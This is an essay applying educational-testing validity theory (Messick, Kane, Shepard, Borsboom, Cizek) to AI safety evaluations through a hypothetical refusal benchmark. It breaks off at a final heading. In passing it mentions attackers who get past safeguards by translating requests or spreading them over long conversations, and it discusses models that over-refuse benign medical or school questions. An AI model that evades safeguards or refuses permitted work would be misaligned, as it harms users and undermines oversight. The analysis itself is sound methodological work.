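# Procedural and Consequential Validity of AI Safety Evaluations

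## What a safety evaluation claims and two ways of judging it

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of an AI system whose result people use to support a claim or decision about the harm the system could do. Companies that build AI models run these evaluations before release, as do government institutes, universities and specialist contractors. Some laws also rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standardised tests with a common scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations.

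A misleading safety evaluation can result in a dangerous model being released or a useful one being held back. In educational and psychological testing, validity means roughly how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Specialists in that field have disagreed for decades over whether the effects of using a test count toward its validity or are a separate matter. AI researchers have adopted this vocabulary and now disagree about the same question.

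### The main kinds of evaluation

Refusal and behaviour benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts that testers run on many models and score in the same way. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of its answers that are toxic or false. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something that would be dangerous if misused, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, whether or not it would agree to do so for an ordinary user. In red teaming, people or other models act as attackers and look for inputs that get past a system's safeguards. They often produce a list of failures without a rate. In human uplift studies, one group of people gets the AI system and another gets only the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. The difference in how far the two groups get with a task related to some harm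 is the marginal uplift. Testers also place AI agents, which are models that can act through software over many steps, in simulated environments with invented files and email accounts, and record what the agents do.

A good result on one kind of evaluation may imply very little about how a model would perform on another. A model that refuses every harmful request in a benchmark may still have a dangerous capability that an attacker could elicit with a method the benchmark does not test.

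All of these evaluations also require a value judgement that an ordinary test of skill does not, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anything can be measured. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, illustrates this with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, and one might judge it less safe for that very reason, since GPT-2 cannot produce a weapon design at all.

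### From test item to effect

In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model complies with 20 and refuses the rest, so its compliance rate is 2%. The developer's rule is to release any model with a rate below 3%, so it releases this one. An evaluation can go wrong at any step between writing the requests and the eventual real-world effects of the release.

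1. Test items: the testers write or collect the 1,000 requests, having settled what "harmful" covers.
2. Responses: the model answers each request under settings that the testers choose, for example one attempt per request or ten.
3. Scoring: a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks each response as compliance or refusal.
4. Score: the testers add up the marks and divide, 20 / 1,000 = 2%.
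5. Interpretation: the developer takes the 2% to mean that the model resists misuse.
6. Decision: 2% lies below the pass mark of 3%, so the developer releases the model.
7. Deployment: the public gets the model and uses it for its own purposes, in ways the testers may not have tried.
8. Effects: the model helps some people and harms others, and the score itself changes what some people do.

Salaudeen and colleagues name the earlier steps in this chain. The set of requests is an instrument, the 2% is a measurement, the reading of that number in its context is an evaluation, and whatever the developer then asserts or decides is a claim. Their own safety example starts with a count of harmful outputs from a language model. If testers take the count on high-stakes medical questions, they can read it as an evaluation of the system's safety in medicine, and someone may then claim that the system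 is ready for deployment. The burden of proof grows with the distance between what the testers measured and what the claim is about. The claim that the model complied with 20 of these requests needs hardly any support beyond the record, while the claim that it resists misuse needs a good deal more. The claim that it is safe enough to release needs a different kind of support, because "enough" involves a view about how much harm is acceptable.

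The first step includes an easily overlooked choice about how to define the concept being measured. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a scheme from political science that separates defining a concept from building an instrument to measure it. Their example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators first pick the groups, then specify which linguistic patterns count as demeaning (comparing a group to an animal, say), and only then decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will count the instances. In the refusal example, a dispute over whether a question about picking locks belongs among the harmful requests is about the concept, while a dispute over whether the classifier can recognise compliance is about the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want the two kept apart partly so that people without technical training can help debate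 the concept, which otherwise tends to be settled implicitly in the code.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A construct is a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Resistance to misuse is a construct because testers have to infer it from refusals, whereas they can find the compliance rate on these 1,000 requests by counting.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when testers repeat the measurement. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so scores can vary between runs. If the developer sent the same 1,000 requests again and got 60 compliances instead of 20, the score would be unreliable, and whether the model met a 3% pass mark for release would depend largely on chance. A reliable score can still mislead. A classifier that marks every answer opening with an apology as a refusal may return a compliance rate of 2% each time, even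 if the model apologises and then supplies the instructions.

Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition of validity from NCME's *Testing Standards*, guidance that the National Council on Measurement in Education issues jointly with two other American associations. The standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this definition, a test can't be called valid without specifying the interpretation and the use. The 2% might be good evidence that the model refuses plainly worded requests from casual users but poor evidence that it would refuse a patient criminal. The psychologist Samuel Messick made much the same point in 1995 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, where he argued that the meaning of the score has to be valid, along with any action that this meaning implies. He used "score" broadly,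 for any summary of consistent behaviour, including qualitative summaries, and he allowed that institutions and objects could have scores too. His terms can therefore be applied to a machine, or to a red team's written findings, without much stretching.

Messick names two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. If all 1,000 requests are single messages in plain English, the test leaves out attackers who translate a request or spread it over a long conversation. Narrowness of this general kind is common. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 look only for risks already known and defined beforehand. Scoring can also be too narrow. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a share of passes and failures, which treats every failure alike. Only 36 distinguish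 degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. In the example, the score would be 2% whether the 20 compliances were insulting limericks or workable recipes for poison.

Construct-irrelevant variance, the other threat, occurs when something besides the construct affects the score. Messick calls it irrelevant easiness when stray clues or familiar material let a test-taker do well without the ability being tested. A model that saw the 1,000 requests in training and learned to refuse those exact wordings looks safer than it is for this reason. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the score instead. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that poor readers fail because of the reading. A safety test has the same defect if its classifier marks any mention of a toxic chemical as compliance, even in a warning not to mix two cleaning products.

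What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, which safety testers have to choose. Suppose a weak model fails to comply with 300 of the requests because it cannot follow them. Those 300 results are contamination if the construct is willingness to refuse. But if the construct is the harm that this model could do today, its incompetence is relevant and belongs in the score. Messick makes a similar allowance in his reading example. If an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that requires reading, it is not a problem that the test requires reading too. If a developer never specifies which of the two constructs it means, it cannot say what contaminates its 2% result.

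### What each view would check

Defenders of the procedural view hold that an evaluation's validity depends only on whether its design, conduct and inference are sound. To judge the 2% result, they would examine the definition of harm and how the testers chose the requests. They would check that the developer tested the version it meant to release, with the same safeguards switched on, and that the requests had not leaked into the training data. They would also ask whether two graders who read the same response usually agree, whether the difference between 2% and 3% is larger than chance could explain, and whether the developer set the 3% rule before it saw the score. If the answers were satisfactory and the developer concluded no more than the evidence supports, they would consider the evaluation valid.

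On the consequential view, the effects of interpreting and using a score also bear on validity. Someone who holds this view would ask all of these questions, and would also ask what happens once people act on the 2%. Perhaps an earlier version scored 6%, and the developer lowered the rate by training the model to refuse more, so a security analyst who needs help with malicious code now gets none. A hospital might take the pass as a reason to skip its own checks. A rival company might train its next model on the same 1,000 requests and score well without building a safer product. A defender of this view would also ask whose idea of harm shaped the requests and who is worse off because of it.

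The first of these two people still cares about the analyst and the hospital. She can object to a test, or even call it off, because of what it does to people, while maintaining that it measured what the developer said it measured. She thinks the hospital's complacency is a reason to act differently, but not a reason to doubt the 2%. The two people agree about the rival's behaviour. Once a company has trained on the requests, its model's next score on the test is contaminated, and an effect of using the test has become a defect in the measurement. They disagree only about harm that leaves the measurement intact.

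Neither label is quite settled. "Procedural validity" is not an established name for a position in this debate, and it has other meanings in other fields. Psychiatric researchers have used it for the agreement between a new diagnostic procedure, such as a scripted interview by a layperson, and an established one. In education, it is used in standard setting, which means deciding where on a scale the pass marks should lie. Kampa, Wagner and Köller, in *The standard setting process*, use it for evidence that a panel carried out the process properly. In their study, nine experts set four cut scores on a science test that 3,641 pupils had taken in their last year at school in a German state. The procedural evidence was mostly favourable, although the experts had little confidence in the cut scores. But when the researchers compared the resulting levels with the subjects that pupils planned to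 study and later did study, the levels were a poor guide to who was prepared for a science degree, which was one of the two things the state ministry wanted from them. Similarly, a careful committee could set a 3% pass mark that does little to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

Kampa and colleagues classify that disappointing comparison under "consequential validity", where others would call it a failure of prediction, so the meaning of this term varies too. Messick, whose work underlies most uses of the term, treated consequences as one aspect of construct validity and did not want the term to name a separate type. AI researchers have mostly not followed him. Wallach and colleagues list consequential validity as one of seven lenses for examining a measurement, and Salaudeen and colleagues count it among five principal forms of validity.

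### Effects of the system and effects of the test

Writers on AI evaluation often fail to separate two meanings of "consequences". One is what the AI system does to people once they can use it. The other is what the use of the test does, including whom it blocks, whom it reassures, and whom it leads to train a model differently. One can be good while the other is bad. Salaudeen and colleagues switch between the two. Their table of definitions says consequential validity concerns the impact of interpreting and using a test, and gives the example that a fixation on olympiad mathematics might narrow AI research. A few paragraphs later, they use the term for whether deploying a model leads to desirable outcomes.

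A model can cause harm even when its safety test was accurate. Suppose the 2% is accurate, and that after release people send the model a million requests much like those in the test. It will comply with about 20,000 of them, and some of those answers will hurt someone. The compliance rate alone doesn't determine how much harm results, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. The injuries may show that setting the pass mark at 3% was reckless, but they don't show that the testers measured anything wrongly, since the model complied at the rate they reported.

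A test can cause harm even when the model is harmless. Suppose a small model for school chemistry can give only information that is already in the textbook. The classifier marks 50 of its answers as compliance because they name dangerous substances, which makes the compliance rate 5%, and the developer retrains the model until it refuses questions on half the syllabus. The test has left the pupils worse off, and Messick would count this harm against its validity because the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement.

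A test can do harm even when it measures accurately. A presentation on the website of NAGB, the board that oversees the main national assessment of American schoolchildren, gives the hypothetical example of a very accurate new test for a type of cancer, after which many people who test positive take their own lives. Similarly, an AI developer might publish the 20 requests that worked, in the interest of openness. The 2% figure would still be accurate, but people could try the published requests on other companies' models.

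The effects of the system and the effects of using the test overlap at the decision to release. If the developer would have released the model whatever its score, the injuries that follow are effects of the system, and the test contributed nothing to them except perhaps false comfort. If a score of 4% would have stopped the release, the score of 2% contributed to it, and the same injuries are also effects of using the test, even if the 2% was accurate.

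## The argument that consequences are part of validity

The case for counting a test's effects toward its validity rests mostly on Messick's work. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) treated whether a test adequately measures a characteristic as a scientific question, and whether it should be used for a given purpose as an ethical question that required appraising the likely social consequences. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) brought both questions into one theory, in which construct validity is the only type of validity.

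Messick attached validity to the interpretations and actions that people base on a score, not to the test itself. If validity covers actions, it must also cover some of their effects. A developer that releases a model because its compliance rate was only 2% assumes that models with such scores do little harm in use, and what happens after release is evidence for or against that assumption.

### One validity with six aspects

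Earlier theorists had divided validity into types. *Evaluating Test Validity*, by the education researcher Lorrie Shepard (1993), recounts how testers came to treat each type as a separate way to get a test approved. For an achievement test, they checked the content against what pupils were supposed to learn. For a selection test, they looked for a correlation with later performance. Only a test of an unseen trait, such as anxiety, seemed to need a theory of what it measured. Messick thought that all of this evidence bears on what the score means, so a tester can't choose one type and ignore the rest. He distinguished six aspects of construct validity, which raise the following questions about the 2%.

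- Content: do the 1,000 requests cover the kinds of misuse that matter, in sensible proportions?
- Substantive: does the model refuse through the process that the testers assume, or does it merely react to words such as "bomb"?
- Structural: does the scoring fit the construct, or does a plain average hide differences between kinds of harm?
- Generalisability: would the result hold for other requests, languages, graders and occasions?
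- External: do models with low compliance rates also resist red teams, as one would expect if both tests measure resistance to misuse?
- Consequential: what values does the score carry as a basis for action, and what are the actual and potential effects of using it, especially where bias or unfairness is possible?

Messick did not require every kind of evidence. A developer that can't follow its users after release may rely more on other evidence if it can argue convincingly that this evidence justifies both the interpretation and the use.

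### The four cells of the matrix

Messick also arranged these concerns in a matrix. Its columns separate interpreting a score from using it, and its rows separate justifying a test by evidence from justifying it by consequences. For the refusal test, the four cells contain roughly these questions.

| | Interpreting the 2% | Using the 2% to decide on release |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does the rate reflect resistance to misuse? | Is that resistance relevant to this release, and is the test useful enough to justify its costs? |
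| Consequences | What values come with calling the rate a measure of "safety"? | What happens to people when the developer releases or withholds models by this rule? |

Evidence for the interpretation is construct validity in the ordinary sense. Using the score requires further evidence of relevance and utility, by which Messick meant the benefits of testing relative to its costs. Resistance to misuse may be nearly irrelevant for a model that only calculates salaries in a payroll office, where a wrong payment is the more likely danger. The consequences of the interpretation are its value implications. If the developer publishes the 2% as a safety score, readers will assume that a model with 1% is better, though that model may only refuse more questions of every kind. Messick suggested appraising the consequences of the use by comparing it with other ways of serving the same purpose. For example,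 a developer could compare a fixed pass mark with a gradual release to a few monitored customers.

In the 1995 version, Messick put construct validity in all four cells, because nobody can weigh the effects of a release rule without knowing what the 2% means. He admitted that the cells overlap, since social consequences are a form of evidence and interpreting a test is a way of using it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, agreed with his theory but called the matrix a mistake. She argued that by drawing separate boxes, he had invited readers to separate the ideas he wanted to join.

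### Why values and side effects bear on meaning

Some measurement specialists complained that Messick was adding values to a technical concept. He replied that the concept had always involved values, starting with the name of the construct. Shepard's 1993 review repeats one of his examples, in which a tester can label the same behaviour "flexibility versus rigidity" or "confusion versus consistency". Each label suggests a different theory to check and a different judgement of the behaviour, because flexibility sounds better than confusion.

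Her own example is the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, which was presented as a measure of developmental maturity. That label suggests a biological process, so the natural advice for a low-scoring child is to wait a year before starting ordinary kindergarten. But scores on the test correlated about as strongly with an intelligence test (0.61) as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64). The test may therefore measure much the same thing as an IQ test, including what a child has had the chance to learn. If so, a low scorer may need teaching more than time. Comparative studies found that the extra year brought no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

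The same can happen with refusals. If a developer calls a 98% refusal rate "safety", its engineers will probably try to raise it, but they might try to lower it if the developer called it "restrictiveness", even though the model's responses would be the same.

Messick's other reason concerns unintended effects. He borrowed the idea of a nomological network from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who used the term for the set of relations that a theory predicts between a construct, other constructs and observable things. A test's intended effects belong in the network as predictions. Messick argued that unintended effects belong there too when they occur, so testers have to account for them in their theory of the construct.

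Suppose the developer retrains its model until the compliance rate falls from 6% to 2%, and nurses who ask about dangerous drug doses then start getting refusals. A model that had become better at resisting misuse should still answer a nurse. The new refusals hinder the nurses, but they are also evidence about what the compliance rate means, because they suggest that it partly measures how strongly the model reacts to alarming words.

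### Messick's condition

Messick wrote that bad effects on people do not by themselves make the use of a test invalid, but that they "should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity". His examples of such sources are the two main threats, underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. Harm that comes from one of these flaws is a measurement problem that validators have to investigate, but he considered harm that follows from an accurate description of people or groups to be a problem of social policy.

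In a hypothetical case of the first kind, a company builds a model for speakers of a regional dialect. The model replies in the dialect, complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses the other 980. The company's classifier was trained only on standard English and misreads 40 of the refusals as compliance, so the reported compliance rate is (20 + 40) / 1,000 = 6%. The company withholds the model because the rate exceeds the 3% pass mark. Speakers of the dialect lose a useful product because the wording of the replies, which has nothing to do with resistance to misuse, raised the score. This is construct-irrelevant variance, and the harm counts against the validity of the test. The company could confirm that the classifier was at fault by having dialect speakers mark the responses again and checking whether the rate drops to 2%.

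Underrepresentation could hurt the same people in a different way. If every test request is in standard English, a model whose safeguards fail in the dialect can pass at 2% and then give the dialect's speakers dangerous answers.

Now suppose another company has a model that helps biologists design vaccines. The model complies with 60 of the 1,000 requests. Specialists mark every response again and agree with the classifier, and further tests with translated requests and long conversations also give about 6%. The company withholds the model, a vaccine arrives a year later than it could have, and people die in the meantime. This harm may be far greater than that to the dialect speakers. Messick's condition still does not count it against the validity of the score, because the score accurately reflected the model's tendency to help with misuse. The deaths are a reason to ask whether 3% is a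 sensible limit for a model with such benefits, or whether vetted laboratories should have had access to it.

Messick applied similar reasoning to good effects. Some employers and testing programmes had adjusted the scores of minority groups to distribute jobs more fairly. He observed that these adjustments deliberately exploit construct-irrelevant variance and distort the meaning of the original score, so psychologists should distinguish them from valid measurement. If a regulator halved the recorded compliance rates of small companies' models to protect competition, the policy might do some good, but the halved rates would no longer measure how often the models complied.

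Messick also counted utility as part of the evidence for a use, so the boundary is less clean than it looks in the two cases. Suppose the vaccine company claims that withholding every model above 3% prevents more harm than it causes. The delayed vaccine is evidence against that claim, even if the 6% is accurate. Messick's condition limits what one can infer about the measurement from the harm, but the company still needs evidence that the release rule does some good, and accurate scores don't provide it.

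### From score to decision, one inference at a time

Michael Kane, another testing theorist, developed a method for identifying which claims need support. As Shepard describes it in her 2016 paper, the tester first writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the decision. Kane called this the interpretive argument and later the interpretation/use argument. The tester then gathers evidence on whether each inference and assumption is plausible.

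Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebraic skills, that the test represents those skills well and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes, less obviously, that high-scoring students would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. If they would do better, the college has no reason to treat the two groups differently, even if the test measures algebra perfectly.

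For the release of the model with the 2% score, the argument might have four steps.

1. From the responses to the score, the developer assumes that the classifier recognises compliance. People can mark a sample of the responses again.
2. From this score to the rate on similar requests, it assumes that the 1,000 requests are a fair sample. It can write new ones and repeat the test.
3. From that rate to resistance to misuse, it assumes that real attackers behave somewhat like the test. A red team can try other methods.
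4. From resistance to release, it assumes that models below 3% do acceptably little harm without extra safeguards, that models above 3% need those safeguards, and that the safeguards would add little to a model that passes.

The last assumption corresponds to Kane's point about the calculus students. If a cheap filter would halve the harm from models on both sides of the pass mark, the developer should install it on all of them, and the 2% would not affect that choice. Writing the argument out makes it easier to see when a developer has excellent evidence for the first step and none for the fourth.

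Messick approved of the method but warned that the written argument may be incomplete. He pointed out that Kane had not examined how the algebra test combined its items. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another, which may place some students badly. A compliance rate has the same property. If 900 of 1,000 requests ask for insults and the other 100 ask for help with weapons, a model that refuses every insult request and complies with 20 of the weapons requests scores 2% overall, although its compliance rate on weapons is 20%.

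Shepard wanted to give consequences more prominence than Messick's scheme did. In 1993 she argued that investigators who begin with the meaning of scores and leave social effects until last usually never get to them. She proposed that they begin by asking what a testing practice is claimed to do. She compared this to drug approval, where researchers have to study a drug's side effects as well as its expected benefits before doctors can prescribe it widely.

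The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* give Shepard a basis for treating consequences as part of validity. Their definition of validity refers to the proposed use of a test, though it does not mention consequences. For Shepard, a proposed use is a set of claims about the good that testing will do, so validators need evidence of the intended effects. She thinks that once they look for intended effects, they also have to consider unintended ones.

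She illustrates this with an American panel on special education that Messick helped to lead. Schools had been using IQ tests to place children in separate classes that were supposed to offer teaching better suited to them. The panel concluded in 1982 that a test is valid for this purpose only if the placement leads to effective teaching. Measures of reading comprehension might be more useful than IQ, but they would fail too if the separate classes didn't work. On this view, an accurate test can be invalid for a given use because the action it leads to does no good. Messick's condition alone would not make such a test invalid, though his demand for evidence of utility might.

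Shepard limits what counts as part of validity. She excludes the price of a test and whether a school district can afford computers to run it, but she includes pupils' unfamiliarity with computers if it hides how well they can read. Validators also do not have to investigate every conceivable side effect, because they can use research on one test to decide where to look in others. For example, studies of high-stakes school tests have shown that teachers drill pupils in the test format, which inflates scores, so anyone who validates a similar test should look for that first.

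Shepard also argues from the public meaning of "validity". In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. Shepard says experts have taught courts and policymakers to expect a valid test to be adequate for its purpose, so they can't quietly switch to a narrower meaning. This is a good reason for a developer to be careful when it tells a regulator that an evaluation is valid, but it gives less reason to treat what a score means and how it is used as one question, since critics such as Gregory Cizek and Denny Borsboom could say openly that they use a narrower definition.

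### What AI researchers took from the theory

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) helped bring these ideas into computer science. It stays fairly close to Messick, treating consequences as one of seven aspects of construct validity. Its central claim also resembles his condition, because it attributes many of the harms of unfair computer systems to a mismatch between a construct and how developers measure it.

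Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But people with poor access to care cost less than others who are equally ill. Black patients therefore had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. Given the racial disparities in American health, they would have expected a pattern closer to the reverse. This harm meets Messick's condition because it comes from measuring cost instead of need.

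In this case the AI system is the measuring instrument. It gives each patient a score and the provider acts on that score, so the effects of deploying the system are the same as the effects of using the test. In a safety evaluation the two are different, because testers measure the language model using a separate set of requests and a classifier. Researchers who apply the vocabulary of fairness to safety can easily mistake the consequences of deploying a model for the consequences of using a test.

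Later definitions are broader than Messick's. Wallach and colleagues credit him with the idea of consequential validity and call it the widest-ranging of their lenses. They include the consequences of the measurement process as well as those of its results. If labelling threats for a safety test distressed crowdworkers, that would count under their definition. Under Messick's condition, it would count against the test's validity only if it resulted from a flaw in the measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, defines consequential validity simply as "the consequences of using the measurements obtained from an evaluation". This definition gives no rule for deciding which consequences make an evaluation less valid.

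Messick put every form of validity under construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues knowingly depart from this and make consequential validity one of five forms, alongside content, criterion, construct and external validity. They do so for a practical reason, which is that a narrow claim may need much less evidence than Messick's full theory seems to require. For example, if scores on one exam reliably predict scores on another, people can use them for that prediction even if nobody agrees on what ability the exams measure.

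The drawback of this separation is that it weakens the link between harm and measurement error. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They warn that people who take a high score as proof of broad reasoning might replace human workers with unsuitable technology. Messick could also count that harm against validity, because the test is too narrow to support the conclusion. But Salaudeen and colleagues also use "consequential validity" for whether deploying a model turns out well, which doesn't require a flaw in the test. Harm from releasing an accurately measured model would then count against consequential validity too.

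De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and would judge machine learning by its effects instead of by the formal properties of a model. Under their criterion, "performative validity", a model is good if its deployment produces the effects that the institution intends, compared with what the institution did before. They write about models that support government decisions, and argue that such a model changes what it predicts. When prosecutors use a score to choose which cases to work on, they interview more witnesses and analyse more evidence in those cases, which makes the cases stronger. Nobody can then check the score against cases it has not affected.

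De Unánue and Sobrino insist on an explicit baseline, which would be useful in safety work too. They describe a system for reducing pretrial detention. Its evaluators compared it with the rule that court services already used, and it produced a smaller and more equitable population of detainees. A developer could compare its 3% pass mark with its previous way of deciding on releases, instead of with an ideal. De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge that choosing which effects to want is political, and they leave that choice to the people with a stake in the decision.

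However, they are judging deployed models, while Messick was judging the interpretation and use of scores. Their criterion can lead to the opposite conclusion from his when applied to a safety test. Suppose a broken classifier produces a 6% compliance rate for every model, and worried developers respond by adding safeguards that prevent real harm. If the institution behind the test wanted that outcome, the test would have performative validity. Messick would still call the score invalid, because it would be 6% whatever the model did.

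## The argument for separating what a score means from whether to use it

The strictest critics of Messick would define validity so that the effects of using a test have no bearing on whether it is valid. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid whatever people do with its readings, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

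Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the reasoning at greater length. He agrees that consequences are central to decisions about using a test, but he thinks they have no place in the definition of validity. He also rejects the views, which Messick shared with most of the field, that validity belongs to interpretations and that it comes in degrees. In his view, validity belongs to the test, which either measures the attribute or doesn't. He illustrates the problem with attributing validity to interpretations by imagining a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation that its scores measure no psychological attribute is very well supported, but nobody would call the test valid.

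He insists on causes because correlations are too easy to find. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but an instrument that records thunder does not measure lightning. Similarly, if newer language models tend to resist misuse better, their release dates will correlate with resistance, but release dates don't measure it.

### Is there such a thing as resistance to misuse?

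Under this definition, the refusal test is valid only if models really differ in resistance to misuse and these differences cause the differences in their compliance rates. But resistance to misuse may not be a single attribute. A model may refuse a request because it learned in training to recognise harmful purposes, because a separate filter blocks certain words, or because it can't follow the request. Its training may also have covered weapons thoroughly and fraud hardly at all.

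A developer could investigate whether a common property is behind both kinds of refusal by changing the model. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 requests concern fraud and 500 concern malicious software, and a model complies with 30 of the fraud requests and 10 of the others. The developer then gives it further training only in refusing fraud. If the counts fall to 9 and 3, that is some evidence of a common property. If they change to 5 and 10, the two kinds of refusal probably depend on different things, and the new compliance rate of 15 / 1,000 = 1.5% just adds the two counts together.

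Borsboom calls such a sum an index. His example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from salary, education and neighbourhood. The components determine the status, whereas in a measurement the attribute determines the scores. He thinks that people choose an index's components by convention and usefulness, so only the individual components can be judged for validity. If resistance to misuse is an index, one can ask whether the fraud requests measure resistance to fraud, but not whether the 2% validly measures resistance in general. This makes it hard to set consequences aside, because the usefulness of an index depends on what people will do with it, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give fraud relative to malicious software.

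A more modest version of the attribute is easier to defend. Borsboom accepts that people can measure things they have invented. If researchers rate the aggression of Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse in five randomly chosen minutes of film, they assume that the characters differ in aggression across all their films and that this overall difference produces the differences in the sample. A developer could likewise define resistance as the refusal rate over a specified population of requests. That rate exists, and a random sample of 1,000 requests from the population will reflect it. But attackers don't choose requests at random from that population, so the developer would have established much less than "resists misuse" suggests.

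The causal requirement also allows other things to affect the scores, as long as the attribute does. Borsboom says that measuring the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce remains valid after a gardener has mown half the lawn. He treats bias in the same way. Even with the classifier that misread refusals in a regional dialect, the reported rate would have risen if the model had complied with another 100 requests, so resistance does affect the score. On Borsboom's definition this test is valid but biased, while Messick would count the bias against its validity.

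Shepard thinks this leaves out too much. She asks whether anyone would accept an intelligence test as valid if the scores also depended on practice with similar questions, and argues that the causal definition works only where the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. Borsboom explicitly allows other causes, but he treats them as part of a separate question, how well the test measures the attribute. Shepard's practical point is stronger, because a regulator who hears that a refusal test is valid would be surprised to learn that leaked requests could account for most of the difference between two models.

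An earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, shows how hard it is to keep values out of even this narrow definition. In it, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh called a test valid if the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. They found that whether the statement is true depends on what "measure" means. One theory of measurement makes nearly all psychological tests invalid, while on one reading of another theory every test is valid for something. Because neither logic nor evidence settles which theory to use, they concluded, to their surprise, that Messick was right that validity involves norms and values. Borsboom later wrote in his dissertation that he no longer accepted this conclusion.

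### Merits that conflict

Borsboom's objection to a broad concept of validity does not depend on his own definition. If evidence, usefulness and social effects all contribute to one overall validity, it should be possible to improve them together. He describes a medical course that selects applicants from two ethnic groups by IQ. The organisers want an unbiased test, the best prediction of who will become a good doctor, and the same pass mark for everyone. But if IQ varies more widely in one group, an unbiased test will generally need a different equation in each group to predict performance. To admit people with the same expected performance, the organisers might have to require 115 in one group and 120 in the other, which would seem unfair. With a single pass mark, they would lose some of the best candidates. A biased test could make the equations match, but it would measure IQ less well,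 and calling all three merits "validity" doesn't help the organisers choose between them.

Measurement and prediction can conflict even when fairness is not at stake. To measure one attribute, a tester selects items that correlate with each other, since they should all reflect the same thing. To predict an outcome, the tester does better with items that each add new information. A developer who wants to measure resistance to fraud might write 1,000 fraud requests, whereas one who wants to predict harm after release would do better with a mixture of requests for fraud, malicious software and dangerous medical advice.

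Deciding whether to release a model looks more like a prediction problem, and Borsboom would ask whether a predictive test is valid only if someone also claims that it measures an attribute. The developer could therefore drop the claim that its model resists misuse and say only that low scores predict little harm. It would no longer need to show that a single attribute exists, but it would need records of the harm that earlier models did, which many developers may find harder to obtain.

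### Two questions that need different evidence

Educational testers were already disputing the role of consequences when W. James Popham and William Mehrens wrote about it in 1997. Borsboom names Popham among the scholars who had put forward ideas related to his own. Mehrens used the example of the PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. He argued that whether a man's high reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what the consequences of any treatment would be, and he thought it unwise to confuse the two.

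Suppose two hospitals use the same PSA test on similar patients. One operates on every man with a high reading, and the other monitors most and operates on a few. The first hospital may do far more harm, but a high reading is equally good evidence of cancer in both. Doctors would check the accuracy of the readings by examining tissue and judge the treatment by following patients for years.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek turns this into a general scheme that separates what test scores mean from whether people should use them for a given purpose. He would reserve "validation" for answering the first question, and he calls answering the second "justification". Unlike Borsboom, he thinks that validity belongs to interpretations and comes in degrees. Messick's critics therefore don't share a single theory, and agree only that the effects of using a test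 are not part of its validity.

Cizek mainly argues that evidence about what a score means cannot make up for missing evidence about whether to use it, or vice versa. His example is an end-of-course biology exam. A close match between the exam and the curriculum supports the conclusion that high scorers know biology, but it doesn't show that schools should withhold diplomas from low scorers. If the exam led more pupils to stay in school, that might be a reason to keep it as a requirement, but it wouldn't show that the exam matched the curriculum.

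In the refusal example, suppose a reviewer gives the developer nine out of ten for evidence that the 2% reflects resistance to misuse, and three for evidence that the 3% rule prevents harm. The average is six. Another developer could get six with a poor test and an excellent release rule. Neither developer could tell from the average whether it needed to improve its test or its rule. Cizek says nobody has ever produced the integrated judgement of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for, and he thinks this is because nobody can.

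Cizek considers it reckless to use scores whose meaning is unsupported, so a score's meaning must be supported before its use can be justified. That support isn't enough to justify the use, though. He would also look at the use's consequences, costs and fairness, and at the alternatives to testing. He suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. He complains that in practice the loudest and best-funded voices often decide how tests are used, and he wants the standards for justifying a use to be as rigorous as those for validating a score's meaning.

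### Golf balls and arm length

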